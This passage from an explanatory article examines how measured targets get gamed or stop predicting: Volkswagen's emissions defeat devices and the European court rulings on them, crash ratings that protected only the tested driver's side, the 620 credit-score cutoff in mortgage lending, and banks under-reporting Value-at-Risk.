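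On September 18, 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over these cars, and another $2.8 billion in criminal penalties.

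### Why certification missed it for years

The American certification test could not have caught the software, because the software responded to that test. The EPA added laboratory tests for hard acceleration and air conditioning in 1996, but these did not help either, because it published their schedules too. Contag and colleagues found profiles that matched both schedules in Audi A3 firmware from 2009. Adding a published test makes it harder to tune an engine for a narrow range of speeds, but a programmer can get around the test by storing one more curve.

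The EPA also tested cars after sale, once they had covered at least 50,000 miles, but Thompson and colleagues point out that these tests used rollers too. Trucks had to meet in-use emissions rules that covered driving outside the official test, and after the 1998 settlements their manufacturers had to pass supplementary tests. For cars, no rule required anyone to compare laboratory results with emissions on the road.

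Federal rules in the eCFR already allowed the EPA to depart from the official schedule when looking for a defeat device. It may test a vehicle on any driving cycle that reflects normal use, and the manufacturer must then show that there is no such device. A week after the Volkswagen notice, the agency announced that it would make this screening part of its routine oversight. DieselNet reports that the screening led to a settlement over nearly a million RAM pickup trucks with Cummins engines. The government alleged that more than 630,000 of them had defeat devices. Unannounced tests give manufacturers less certainty because they cannot prepare for them, but those whose emission controls work the same way everywhere have less to fear.

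### Controls that weaken in the cold

Many European diesels reduce their emission controls in cold weather. The software can do this by reading the outside temperature, without recognising a test cycle. The European laboratory test never went below 20°C, so it did not measure the extra emissions from an engine that recirculates less exhaust below 15°C.

The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) shows how to look for such controls without access to the software. The ICCT varied one condition at a time on two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars. Exhaust recirculation and urea treatment both became less effective at around 12°C. Recirculation also depended on engine temperature, and urea treatment on something that increased after the engine started, such as time or distance. When several effects coincided, NOx reached 20 times the limit. The ICCT calls these "potential" defeat devices because outside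 testing can show that a control weakens but not whether the manufacturer had a lawful reason.

Manufacturers say engines need protection from condensation. Cold exhaust gas does condense, and the moisture and soot can foul the valves and coolers of the recirculation system. When American truck manufacturers adopted recirculation to comply with their settlement, the EPA worried that their plans to protect engines from condensation and overheating would undo much of the benefit of recirculation. It accepted limited use of these protections after more than a year of negotiation. Caterpillar, which had chosen another technology, challenged its competitors' approvals, but the court rejected the challenge. The EPA examined the protections before the engines went on sale, whereas in Europe such protections mostly reached the courts after millions of cars were on the road.

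In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a French case that the European exception for engine protection applies only to preventing sudden damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Preventing an engine from gradually ageing or clogging does not qualify.

In July 2022 the court ruled on three cases from Austria about Volkswagens that recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. This software came from the update that had replaced the company's original switching software, and the German approval authority had accepted it. The court held that it was a defeat device, because temperatures and altitudes outside these limits are a normal part of driving in Europe. A manufacturer could justify such a device only if it was strictly necessary to avoid an immediate and dangerous failure, and if no other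 technical solution existed when the car was approved. Even then, the device would be illegal if it had to operate for most of the year, because the exception would apply more often than the rule.

A court can apply that last condition by comparing a threshold of 15°C with weather records, without deciding whose account of soot and valves is right. The condition also means that manufacturers cannot lawfully sell an engine that truly needs protection through a German winter, spring and autumn. An emissions control that weakens only in severe frost might still be legal.

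Later rulings let more people rely on this reading. In November 2022 the Court of Justice allowed environmental associations to challenge approvals, and a German administrative court soon found that the authority had been wrong to accept the temperature limits in one Volkswagen model. In March 2023, in a case about a Mercedes, the Court of Justice held that buyers could claim compensation from a manufacturer even if it had not intended to deceive them. Germany's highest civil court then set the amount at 5 to 15% of the purchase price.

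## Improvement limited to the tested conditions: crash tests

Unlike a diesel engine, which can run differently in the laboratory and on the road, a car's body is the same in both places. Steel that protects a dummy will also protect a person in the same seat and the same kind of crash. But a manufacturer can strengthen only the part of the car that the testers hit, or design only for the body size that the dummy represents. Crash ratings are unusually easy to check, because American authorities record which cars drivers die in.

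### From a crash to a rating

American law sets minimum crash-safety requirements for every new car. In the early 1990s, a dummy in a 30 mph crash into a barrier could score no more than 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion, 60 g at the chest and 2,250 pounds of force on each thigh bone. NHTSA also publishes ratings for buyers under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). NHTSA's *Frontal New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2004) describes the frontal rating test as almost identical to the legal one, but the rating test ran at 35 mph, which gave the car about 36% more kinetic energy.

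NHTSA now works out its frontal stars in these steps:

1. Technicians belt a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman into the front passenger seat. They then crash the car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph.
2. Instruments record what happens to each dummy's head, neck, chest and legs.
3. Injury-risk curves convert the readings into chances of serious injury, meaning one that needs hospital treatment.
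4. NHTSA combines the chances for each dummy as if the injuries were independent. Chances of 3% for the head, 4% for the neck, 5% for the chest and 2% for the legs give 1 − (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 13%.
5. A combined chance under 10% earns five stars, 10 to 15% four, 15 to 20% three, 20 to 40% two, and anything higher one. The dummy in this example gets four.

A crash into a fixed barrier resembles a head-on collision between two similar cars, so NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal stars only between vehicles within 250 pounds of each other. A small car with five stars may protect its driver less well than a heavy pickup with four. In the side barrier test, the same 3,000-pound barrier hits every vehicle at 38.5 mph, so buyers can compare those stars across all sizes.

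The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its frontal tests, only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Its engineers consider the dummy's readings, how well the belts and air bags controlled the dummy's movement, and how far the structure pushes into the cabin, known as intrusion.

Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, scores each car on adult occupants, child occupants, pedestrians and safety technology. Its *Assessment Protocol Overall Rating* (2021) sets a minimum for each score at every star level. In 2023 and 2024, five stars required at least 80% for adults and children and 70% for pedestrians and safety technology. A car that scored 95% for adults, 90% for children and 85% for pedestrians but 65% for safety technology got only four stars, because a high score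 in one area could not make up for a low one in another.

### The side of the car that nobody tested

By 2012 virtually every new model earned a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. Yet small overlap crashes, in which a front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole, made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars. In these crashes the impact can miss the car's main front structure. IIHS therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. At first only about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor.

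Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
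| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Same structural result, but the driver dummy's head slid between the air bags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off |
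| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked asymmetrical. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side. Even an engineer would have needed a crash test to discover this difference.

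This comparison is close to a natural experiment, because each model had the same crash on both sides and only one side had counted towards a rating. The best objection is that cars are never quite symmetrical, since the supports for the steering column and pedals also brace the driver's side, as Mazda pointed out in a statement quoted in *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*. IIHS accepts that this matters, and says normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V.

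Two further crashes make it hard to explain the larger differences that way. IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left, testers run the 40% test on that side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it regularly tested only the driver's side. The RAV4 protected both sides in the 40% test but only the driver's side in the small overlap test.

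The work on the driver's side was a real improvement, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to start there if that let them improve more models quickly. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer could reasonably have assumed that a good rating covered both front seats.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none had a marginal or poor rating for structure, and that the most urgent remaining problem was how well belts and air bags protected the head. These cars were different models from the SUVs tested in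 2016, so their better results don't show how much manufacturers had changed since then. By 2023, nearly every vehicle earned a good rating on both sides.

### Do drivers of better-rated cars die less often?

Comparing death rates by model is a poor check on crash-test results because the rates mostly reflect who drives each model. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) reports that, among cars of model years 1985 to 1987, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths per million registered cars a year and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. A Corvette is not plausibly nine times as dangerous in the same crash. Adjusting for car size and the driver's age and sex narrows the gap but doesn't remove the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's adjusted death rate was 36% higher.

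If careful drivers prefer highly rated cars, those cars will have low death rates even if the rating doesn't measure safety. Counting deaths per crash instead of per registered car removes the effect of how often people crash, but not the effects of how fast they were going or whether they wore seat belts.

Kahane avoided most of this by studying head-on collisions, because once two cars have hit each other, it hardly matters which driver was careful beforehand. The sample was 396 fatal collisions between cars of model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore belts and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. Kahane used formulas based on the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to predict how many drivers would die in each group of cars, then compared the predictions with the actual deaths.

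In 125 of the collisions, one model's dummy had recorded more than 56 g at the chest and the other's had not. The formulas predicted 68.2 driver deaths in the cars with the higher readings, but 80 drivers died. They predicted 77.6 deaths in the other cars, where 74 drivers died. After adjusting for these predictions, drivers of the cars with lower readings had a 19% lower risk of death. The same method gave a 14% lower risk for cars that scored under 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion than for those that scored over 1,200. A score combining all the readings gave a 26% lower risk, but Kahane had chosen its weights to fit these same collisions, so that estimate is somewhat high.

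Kahane estimated that, overall, a car with acceptable results had a 15 to 25% lower risk than a car of equal weight with poor results. The boundary that best separated safer from less safe cars was close to the legal limits, even though the head limit had not come from any decision about acceptable risk. For cars that did better than this boundary, the test was of little use to buyers, since cars with exceptional results were not significantly safer than average ones.

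The force on the thigh bones also predicted deaths, with a 20% difference in risk, although leg injuries alone are seldom fatal. Kahane could not fully explain this link, but noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading. The thigh reading had predictive validity for deaths without much construct validity. A manufacturer who only padded the dashboard at knee height would make the reading a weaker predictor.

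IIHS has tested its own ratings in several studies. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund studied crashes from 2000 to 2009 in 72 groups of models. All the models had standard side air bags for the head and torso, so the estimates would not simply measure the benefit of having air bags.

| Side rating for the driver | Driver deaths in left-side crashes per million registered vehicles a year | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes | Risk per crash compared with poor, after adjustment |
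|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 17.11 | 347 | – |

Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight changed the results little. The gap was almost the same per registered vehicle (75%) as per crash (73%). It would have been much larger per registered vehicle if better-rated cars had simply attracted people who crash less. However, people in good-rated cars also died less often in other types of crash. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger car bodies, which is plausible because the structure rating had the strongest link with deaths, but the same pattern would appear if drivers of these cars were more cautious or wore seat belts more often.

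Head-on collisions are again a stricter test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reported that when a good-rated vehicle hit a poor-rated one, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the good-rated vehicle. The confidence limits were 28% and 91%, so the size of the reduction is much less certain than its direction.

The small overlap rating is less strongly linked to deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, used similar controls and found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and a statistically insignificant 5% for marginal ones. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*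 (2023), federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, so the sample covered all frontal crashes. If a quarter of the deaths came from small overlaps and the redesigns helped only there, a 12% reduction overall would mean a reduction of almost 50% in those crashes.

Cars became safer while manufacturers were improving their scores. Kahane found that belted drivers' risk in head-on collisions was 24% lower in 1987–91 cars than in 1979–82 cars, while the share of cars with poor combined scores fell from 49% to 9%. The ratings do not account for all of this improvement, since the law also began to require air bags or automatic belts.

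### Whom the dummy represents

Ratings can also favour people who resemble the dummy. NHTSA's frontal test puts a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat. The usual female dummy is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, which represents the smallest 5% of American women rather than the average, according to Future Transport News' *Design details finalised for first-of-its-kind female crash test dummy*. Engineers designed it by scaling down the average male dummy.

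Women have a higher risk than men of some crash injuries. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), a study for NHTSA, combined two national crash samples covering 2000 to 2022. In announcing the results, NHTSA said women's risk of a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash was 46% higher than men's, and their risk of a foot or ankle injury was 128% higher. The differences in serious head, chest and abdominal injuries in frontal crashes were not statistically significant.

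The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a similar crash has narrowed. NHTSA estimates that a woman in a front seat was 18% more likely to die than a man in vehicles of model years 1960 to 2009. The estimate falls to 6.3% for model years 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% for model years 2015 to 2020. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) gives a higher figure of 12% for 25-year-olds in passenger cars, but it covers crashes from 2010 to 2020, and many of the cars in them were built before 2010.

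Part of the injury gap between women and men comes from their vehicles rather than their bodies, the same selection problem that affects the ratings. In IIHS's crash data, more than 20% of the men but fewer than 5% of the women were in pickups, according to its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*. Men are also more often in the striking car, where the risk is lower. After allowing for such differences among belted drivers in frontal crashes, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) found in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* that the odds of a serious injury, excluding arms and legs, were about equal (a ratio of 0.98). The odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times as high for women, mostly because of arm and leg injuries.

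Brumbelow and Jermakian found that safer designs had helped women at least as much as men against most injuries, so the evidence does not support the claim that ratings protect only men. But NHTSA's stars reflect only serious injuries, and the clearest remaining disadvantage for women is in moderate ones. A manufacturer can therefore do nothing to reduce moderate injuries without losing a star.

Dummy size probably matters more for whiplash. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 at 16 km/h, using dummies of an average woman and an average man. The two seats had protected women and men differently in real crashes. The dummies also moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that tests with one cannot show how the other would respond. The study covered only two seats, but it was the first published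 test of this kind to use average-sized dummies of both sexes.

NHTSA's new female dummy, THOR-05F, is also the size of a small woman, but it has a more lifelike design, based on data from women, and more than 150 sensors. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) traces it to three prototypes built between 2015 and 2018. Rear-seat crash tests then damaged the chest and broke sensors, so engineers redesigned and retested it. In November 2025 the Transportation Department announced that the specifications were final, which allowed companies to start building the dummy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Will This Newly Approved Crash Test Dummy Make Car Accidents Less Deadly* calls this a first step towards its possible use in safety tests.

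NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) lists the remaining work. The agency has not finished the injury criteria or the procedure for seating the dummy, and it still has to test the updated version in a range of cars. Without injury criteria, nobody can convert the forces and distances the sensors measure into a chance of injury, and then into a star rating. Researchers are developing the criteria by running matched tests on the dummy and on female cadavers. NHTSA is also collecting data to help it decide whether it needs an average-sized female dummy.

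### When almost every car gets top marks

As a rating programme succeeds and most cars score well, its ratings become less useful to buyers. NHTSA calculated in *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) that fewer than 30% of 1979 models would have earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test, compared with 98% of 2007 models. The campaign group Public Citizen had already complained in its *Comments on Frontal NCAP* that the stars were becoming less useful for comparing cars, with 88% of 2003 models earning four or five.

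The high marks reflect real improvements, and the test may still discourage manufacturers from weakening their cars. But NHTSA had not substantially revised its tests or criteria since introducing them, so manufacturers had little reason to work on anything else. When NHTSA asked for suggestions in 2007, Consumers Union and Public Citizen wanted an offset frontal test, while IIHS and Subaru wanted a test against a narrow object such as a pole. General Motors replied that a pole test was unlikely to improve structures much. NHTSA kept the full-width test and instead changed the dummies and injury criteria, added the side pole test and created the overall score. When IIHS ran its own corner test five years later, only about one vehicle in ten earned a good rating, which suggests General Motors had underestimated the room for improvement.

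The revised stars appeared in 2010, and some cars lost stars even though the cars had not changed. NHTSA suggested that the new dummies might have revealed weaknesses that the old ones missed, according to *NHTSA Revamps Five-Star Safety Ratings* (2010). Buyers could no longer directly compare a used car's stars with a new car's.

Later revisions have been slow. In 2015 NHTSA was considering an angled frontal test, new dummies, a measure of brain injury from rotation and a pedestrian test. The frontal rating still uses the full-width barrier. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed the pedestrian test in September 2026, with the result shown separately as a pass or fail. NHTSA's own conditions for any update may be one reason for the delay. They include an objective test procedure and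 existing vehicle designs that could meet it, so at least one manufacturer usually has to solve a problem before the agency will rate the others on it.

IIHS adds a harder test when the old one no longer distinguishes between vehicles. The share of vehicles with a good side rating rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% of those it tested in 2010. IIHS has since introduced a side test with 82% more energy, and dozens of vehicles that had been rated good dropped to marginal or poor, according to Informed for Life's *Why NHTSA's 5-Star Ratings*, a page on an independent car safety website.

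Euro NCAP raises its minimums on a published schedule, so manufacturers know about a change before it takes effect. Euro NCAP (2021) lists a minimum pedestrian score of 50% for four stars before 2023 and 60% for 2023 and 2024. A car that scored 55% for pedestrians could have four stars under the old minimum but at most three under the new one.

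## Scores that stop predicting: credit scores and banks' own risk models

A credit score can lose predictive validity even if nobody tampers with it, because it forecasts what borrowers will do and the lenders who use it also decide who becomes a borrower. A crash rating is more stable because publishing it does not change how a car will crumple. The risk models behind banks' capital requirements can go wrong in the same way as credit scores, and a bank saves money when its model's risk estimate is too low.

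### What a credit score ranks

The standard score in American mortgage lending is FICO, named after its developer, the Fair Isaac Company. According to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007), it ranks people by the probability that they will have a credit problem in the next two years, anything from a single missed payment to bankruptcy.

Analysts build a credit score from old credit files and records of who missed payments in the following two years. A statistical procedure finds the weights on the items in the file that best separate those people from the rest. Analysts then convert the estimated probabilities of missed payments into points. Nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

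The credit file covers things such as how much a person owes and on what types of credit, but not income or assets. Two people with the same record of borrowing get the same score even if one of them is about to lose a job. A score of 620 also doesn't stand for a fixed chance of default. More people with that score will default in a recession than in a boom, and the score still ranks borrowers well as long as people with 680 default less often. Mortgages also last far longer than the two years the score is meant to predict. Researchers at Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages, found in 1993 that the score's predictive power was about a quarter lower over three to five years.

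### The 620 line: part rule, part custom

Freddie Mac and its larger rival Fannie Mae are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, which can then lend the money again. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, trace the 620 line to letters the two companies sent to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac set three levels of scrutiny:

- Above 660, the lender needed to do only a basic review.
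- From 620 to 660, it had to examine the borrower's whole credit history.
- Below 620, it had to be "cautious" and do a particularly detailed review. Unless there were extenuating circumstances, it should take the score as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay.

Fannie Mae adopted similar score thresholds. According to one account, it did so quickly because lenders had begun sending it the loans that Freddie Mac turned down. Fannie Mae's research had found that borrowers with scores of 620 or less made up a very small share of all borrowers but about half of eventual defaults.

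The letters bound lenders by contract, and a lender that ignored them could lose its right to sell loans to the companies. They required closer review of borrowers who scored below 620 but did not require lenders to reject them. Fannie Mae wrote in 1997 that it did not specify a minimum score. Keys and colleagues call 620 a minimum threshold, which is closer to how many people in the industry talked about it than to what the letters required.

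Software then spread the 620 cutoff well beyond the loans the two companies bought. Both companies gave lenders programs that either approved an application or referred it to a person for review, and a score of 619 made a referral more likely than a score of 620. Lenders used these programs even for mortgages they meant to keep or sell to someone else. Keys and colleagues surveyed leading lenders in the subprime market, which served riskier borrowers at higher cost, and found that nearly all of them used the 620 cutoff.

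Fannie Mae did not set a true minimum credit score until 2008, and it allowed some exceptions. By 2025 its software required a score of 620 from a single borrower, or an average of 620 across several. Fannie Mae removed this requirement for new applications from November 16, 2025 (Fannie Mae, 2025). The software now relies on its own analysis of risk factors (Orrick, *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score*, 2025). Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" (Mortgage Professional America, *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*, 2025).

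### Why loans at 620 defaulted more than loans at 619

Keys and colleagues used the line to study securitisation, in which lenders sell loans that a financial firm bundles into securities for investors. They suspected that lenders check borrowers less carefully when someone else will bear the loss. Investors see "hard" information, such as a credit score, but not the "soft" information a loan officer can gather by asking questions, such as whether an applicant's income is likely to last.

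They argue that investors preferred loans with scores of 620 or more, so lenders could sell those loans more easily. People who score 619 and 620 are almost identical, and the number of Americans at each score changes smoothly. So if loans at 620 default more often than loans at 619, lenders probably took less care over them.

They examined more than a million securitised subprime loans for home purchases from 2001 to 2006. Among loans for which the lender had asked for little or no proof of income, about twice as many were just above the line as just below it. Interest rates and deposits were similar on both sides. Yet the loans just above the line, whose borrowers had higher scores, defaulted more often within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, when the average default rate was about 5%.

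The cluster of loans just above the credit-score threshold formed because lenders approved more borrowers who were already above it. Borrowers had not raised their scores in large numbers, which takes three to six months. A cluster like this usually suggests that the people subject to a threshold have adjusted to meet it, as when Japanese carmakers made their cars heavier.

Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders looked harder at applicants below 620 but give a different reason. A detailed review costs about the same for every applicant, so it pays for itself only above a certain level of risk. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs the lender $20,000. The review then pays for itself if more than 10% of applicants would default. Of 1,000 applicants just on the risky side of that line, about 100 would default. The lender reviews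 them all, rejects 50 of those 100 and makes 950 loans, of which 5.3% go bad. The lender skips the review for 1,000 applicants just on the safe side and lends to all of them, and about 10% of those loans go bad. The default rate is therefore nearly twice as high just on the safe side, even if the lender never sells a loan.

The two explanations differ on whether the share of loans that lenders sold also rises at 620. Keys and colleagues could not measure this in their main data, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data on over half of outstanding American mortgages, including loans that lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from 23.2%, and by 2.1 points at 660. The share sold fell slightly at both lines. Among larger loans, which the two companies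 could not buy, the default rate rose by 3.4 points at 620, while the share sold rose by about two points, from 81%. The lines also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had stopped.

Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation with a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that made loans harder to sell, and later relaxed them. The differences at a score of 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

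Keys, Seru and Vig, three of the original researchers, replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) with data that included loans banks had kept. They concluded that for subprime loans with little documentation, both the share sold and the time it took to sell them affected how carefully lenders checked borrowers. They had also argued that Bubb and Kaufman wrongly pooled two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They added that asking for proof of income is part of checking a borrower, so studying only loans without it distorts the comparison.

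Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on where the cutoff came from. The letters told lenders to change their reviews at exactly these scores, which is enough to produce the jump in defaults. But this does not show whether selling loans made lenders less careful across the whole range of scores.

### How a default model failed

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested that broader claim without relying on the 620 line. They fitted a statistical model to subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of them. The model predicted default within two years from the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house price, the interest rate and a few other terms. They then applied it to loans from later years, when the securitised share averaged about 70%.

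For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, and in most years for those who gave little proof of income. Loan officers learn the most from questioning these borrowers.

A credit score can become less predictive even when neither the applicants nor the scoring formula has changed. Suppose that some applicants have secure incomes and others do not, and the credit file does not record the difference. Forty percent of those with insecure incomes will default. In the early years, loan officers interview every applicant and turn away three-quarters of those with insecure incomes. Later they stop interviewing and approve everyone.

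| | Score of 600 | Score of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with secure incomes | 800, of whom 5% default | 980, of whom 1% default |
| Applicants with insecure incomes | 200 | 20 |
| Loans and defaults with interviews | 850 loans, 60 defaults (7.1%) | 985 loans, 12 defaults (1.2%) |
| Loans and defaults without interviews | 1,000 loans, 120 defaults (12.0%) | 1,000 loans, 18 defaults (1.8%) |

A model fitted to the early loans predicts a 7.1% default rate for a score of 600, because the interviews had removed most of the bad risks before the data were collected. Once the interviews stop, the true rate is 12%. At a score of 750, the error is about half a percentage point. The score still ranks the two groups correctly, so a lender who uses it only to decide whom to examine more closely may not notice a problem. An investor who uses the predicted rate to price the loans will lose money.

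Rajan and colleagues found indirect evidence in interest rates that lenders had stopped asking some questions. In 1997, the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained only about 3% of the variation in rates. By 2006, they explained almost half, which suggests that lenders were relying less on other information.

Falling house prices could also explain the excess defaults. To account for them, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows how far defaults exceeded the prediction, in percentage points.

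| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier loans | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices explain much of the failure for these two years, but not for loans made up to 2004, since national prices were still rising over the following two years. In a check on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low, errors were close to zero for borrowers with little documentation. But other default models have failed when there was almost no private securitisation, so lenders' incentives are probably one cause among several.

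Goodhart's original wording fits this case well. Scores did predict defaults, but the relationship depended on how lenders treated applicants after seeing their scores. Frequent refitting helps, as the table shows, but a model fitted to past loans always lags lenders who are still changing their behaviour.

### Value-at-Risk: a bank measures itself

In 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards, let banks use their own models to set capital for trading losses. The models calculated Value-at-Risk, or VaR. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

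Banks had to hold capital of at least three times their ten-day 99% VaR. The Committee allowed them to convert a one-day figure into a ten-day one by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, so a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million needed about $95 million.

Supervisors check the model by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the reported VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three in a year of about 250 trading days. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at three. The multiplier rises in the yellow zone, which covers five to nine exceptions, and reaches four in the red zone, which starts at ten.

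If the bank reports $8 million instead of $10 million, its requirement falls by $19 million to $76 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it can expect about eight exceptions over the next year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $95 million. The penalty restores the requirement to what accurate reporting would have produced, but it does not take back what the bank saved while the exceptions were building up, so a bank that is short of capital now may find underreporting worthwhile.

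Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argued that risk models would fail as regulatory tools even if banks reported honestly. He derived a corollary from Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." Risk modellers, he wrote, treat markets as meteorologists treat the weather, as something their forecasts do not change. But when many banks use similar models and limits, a rise in measured risk makes them all sell the same assets at once, which pushes prices down further and raises measured risk again. He thought this had happened during the Russian crisis of 1998, when the volatility of some assets more than doubled.

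His other example, the stock market crash of 1987, weakens the case against regulation in particular. Many investors used the same automatic hedging strategy and made the fall worse, although regulation played no direct part. Shared models can be dangerous even when no rule requires them, though a rule that requires everyone to use them can make behaviour more uniform.

Daníelsson also tested common models on market data from the 1990s, where regulatory pressure played no part, and found them unreliable. The simplest produced between 0.37 and 2.18 times the expected number of exceptions, depending on the asset and the settings. It was not uncommon for a VaR figure to double from one day to the next. So some failures that look like gaming may be ordinary error, and any study of under-reporting has to separate the two.

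### Evidence that banks under-report

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tries to detect under-reporting in data on large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes large risks should report a large VaR, so banks that report honestly should all average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, whatever risks they take.

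The models overstated risk in calm years and badly understated it in the crisis. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall average of 0.54 looks like good calibration.

A crisis can surprise honest modellers too, so it is more telling to compare banks within the same quarter, allowing for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the average. The effect was stronger in banks that relied more on trading. It was also stronger after poor stock returns and during stress across the financial system, when new capital is hardest to raise. Weakly capitalised banks also adjusted their VaR less when markets became more volatile, which may be one way they kept the figure low.

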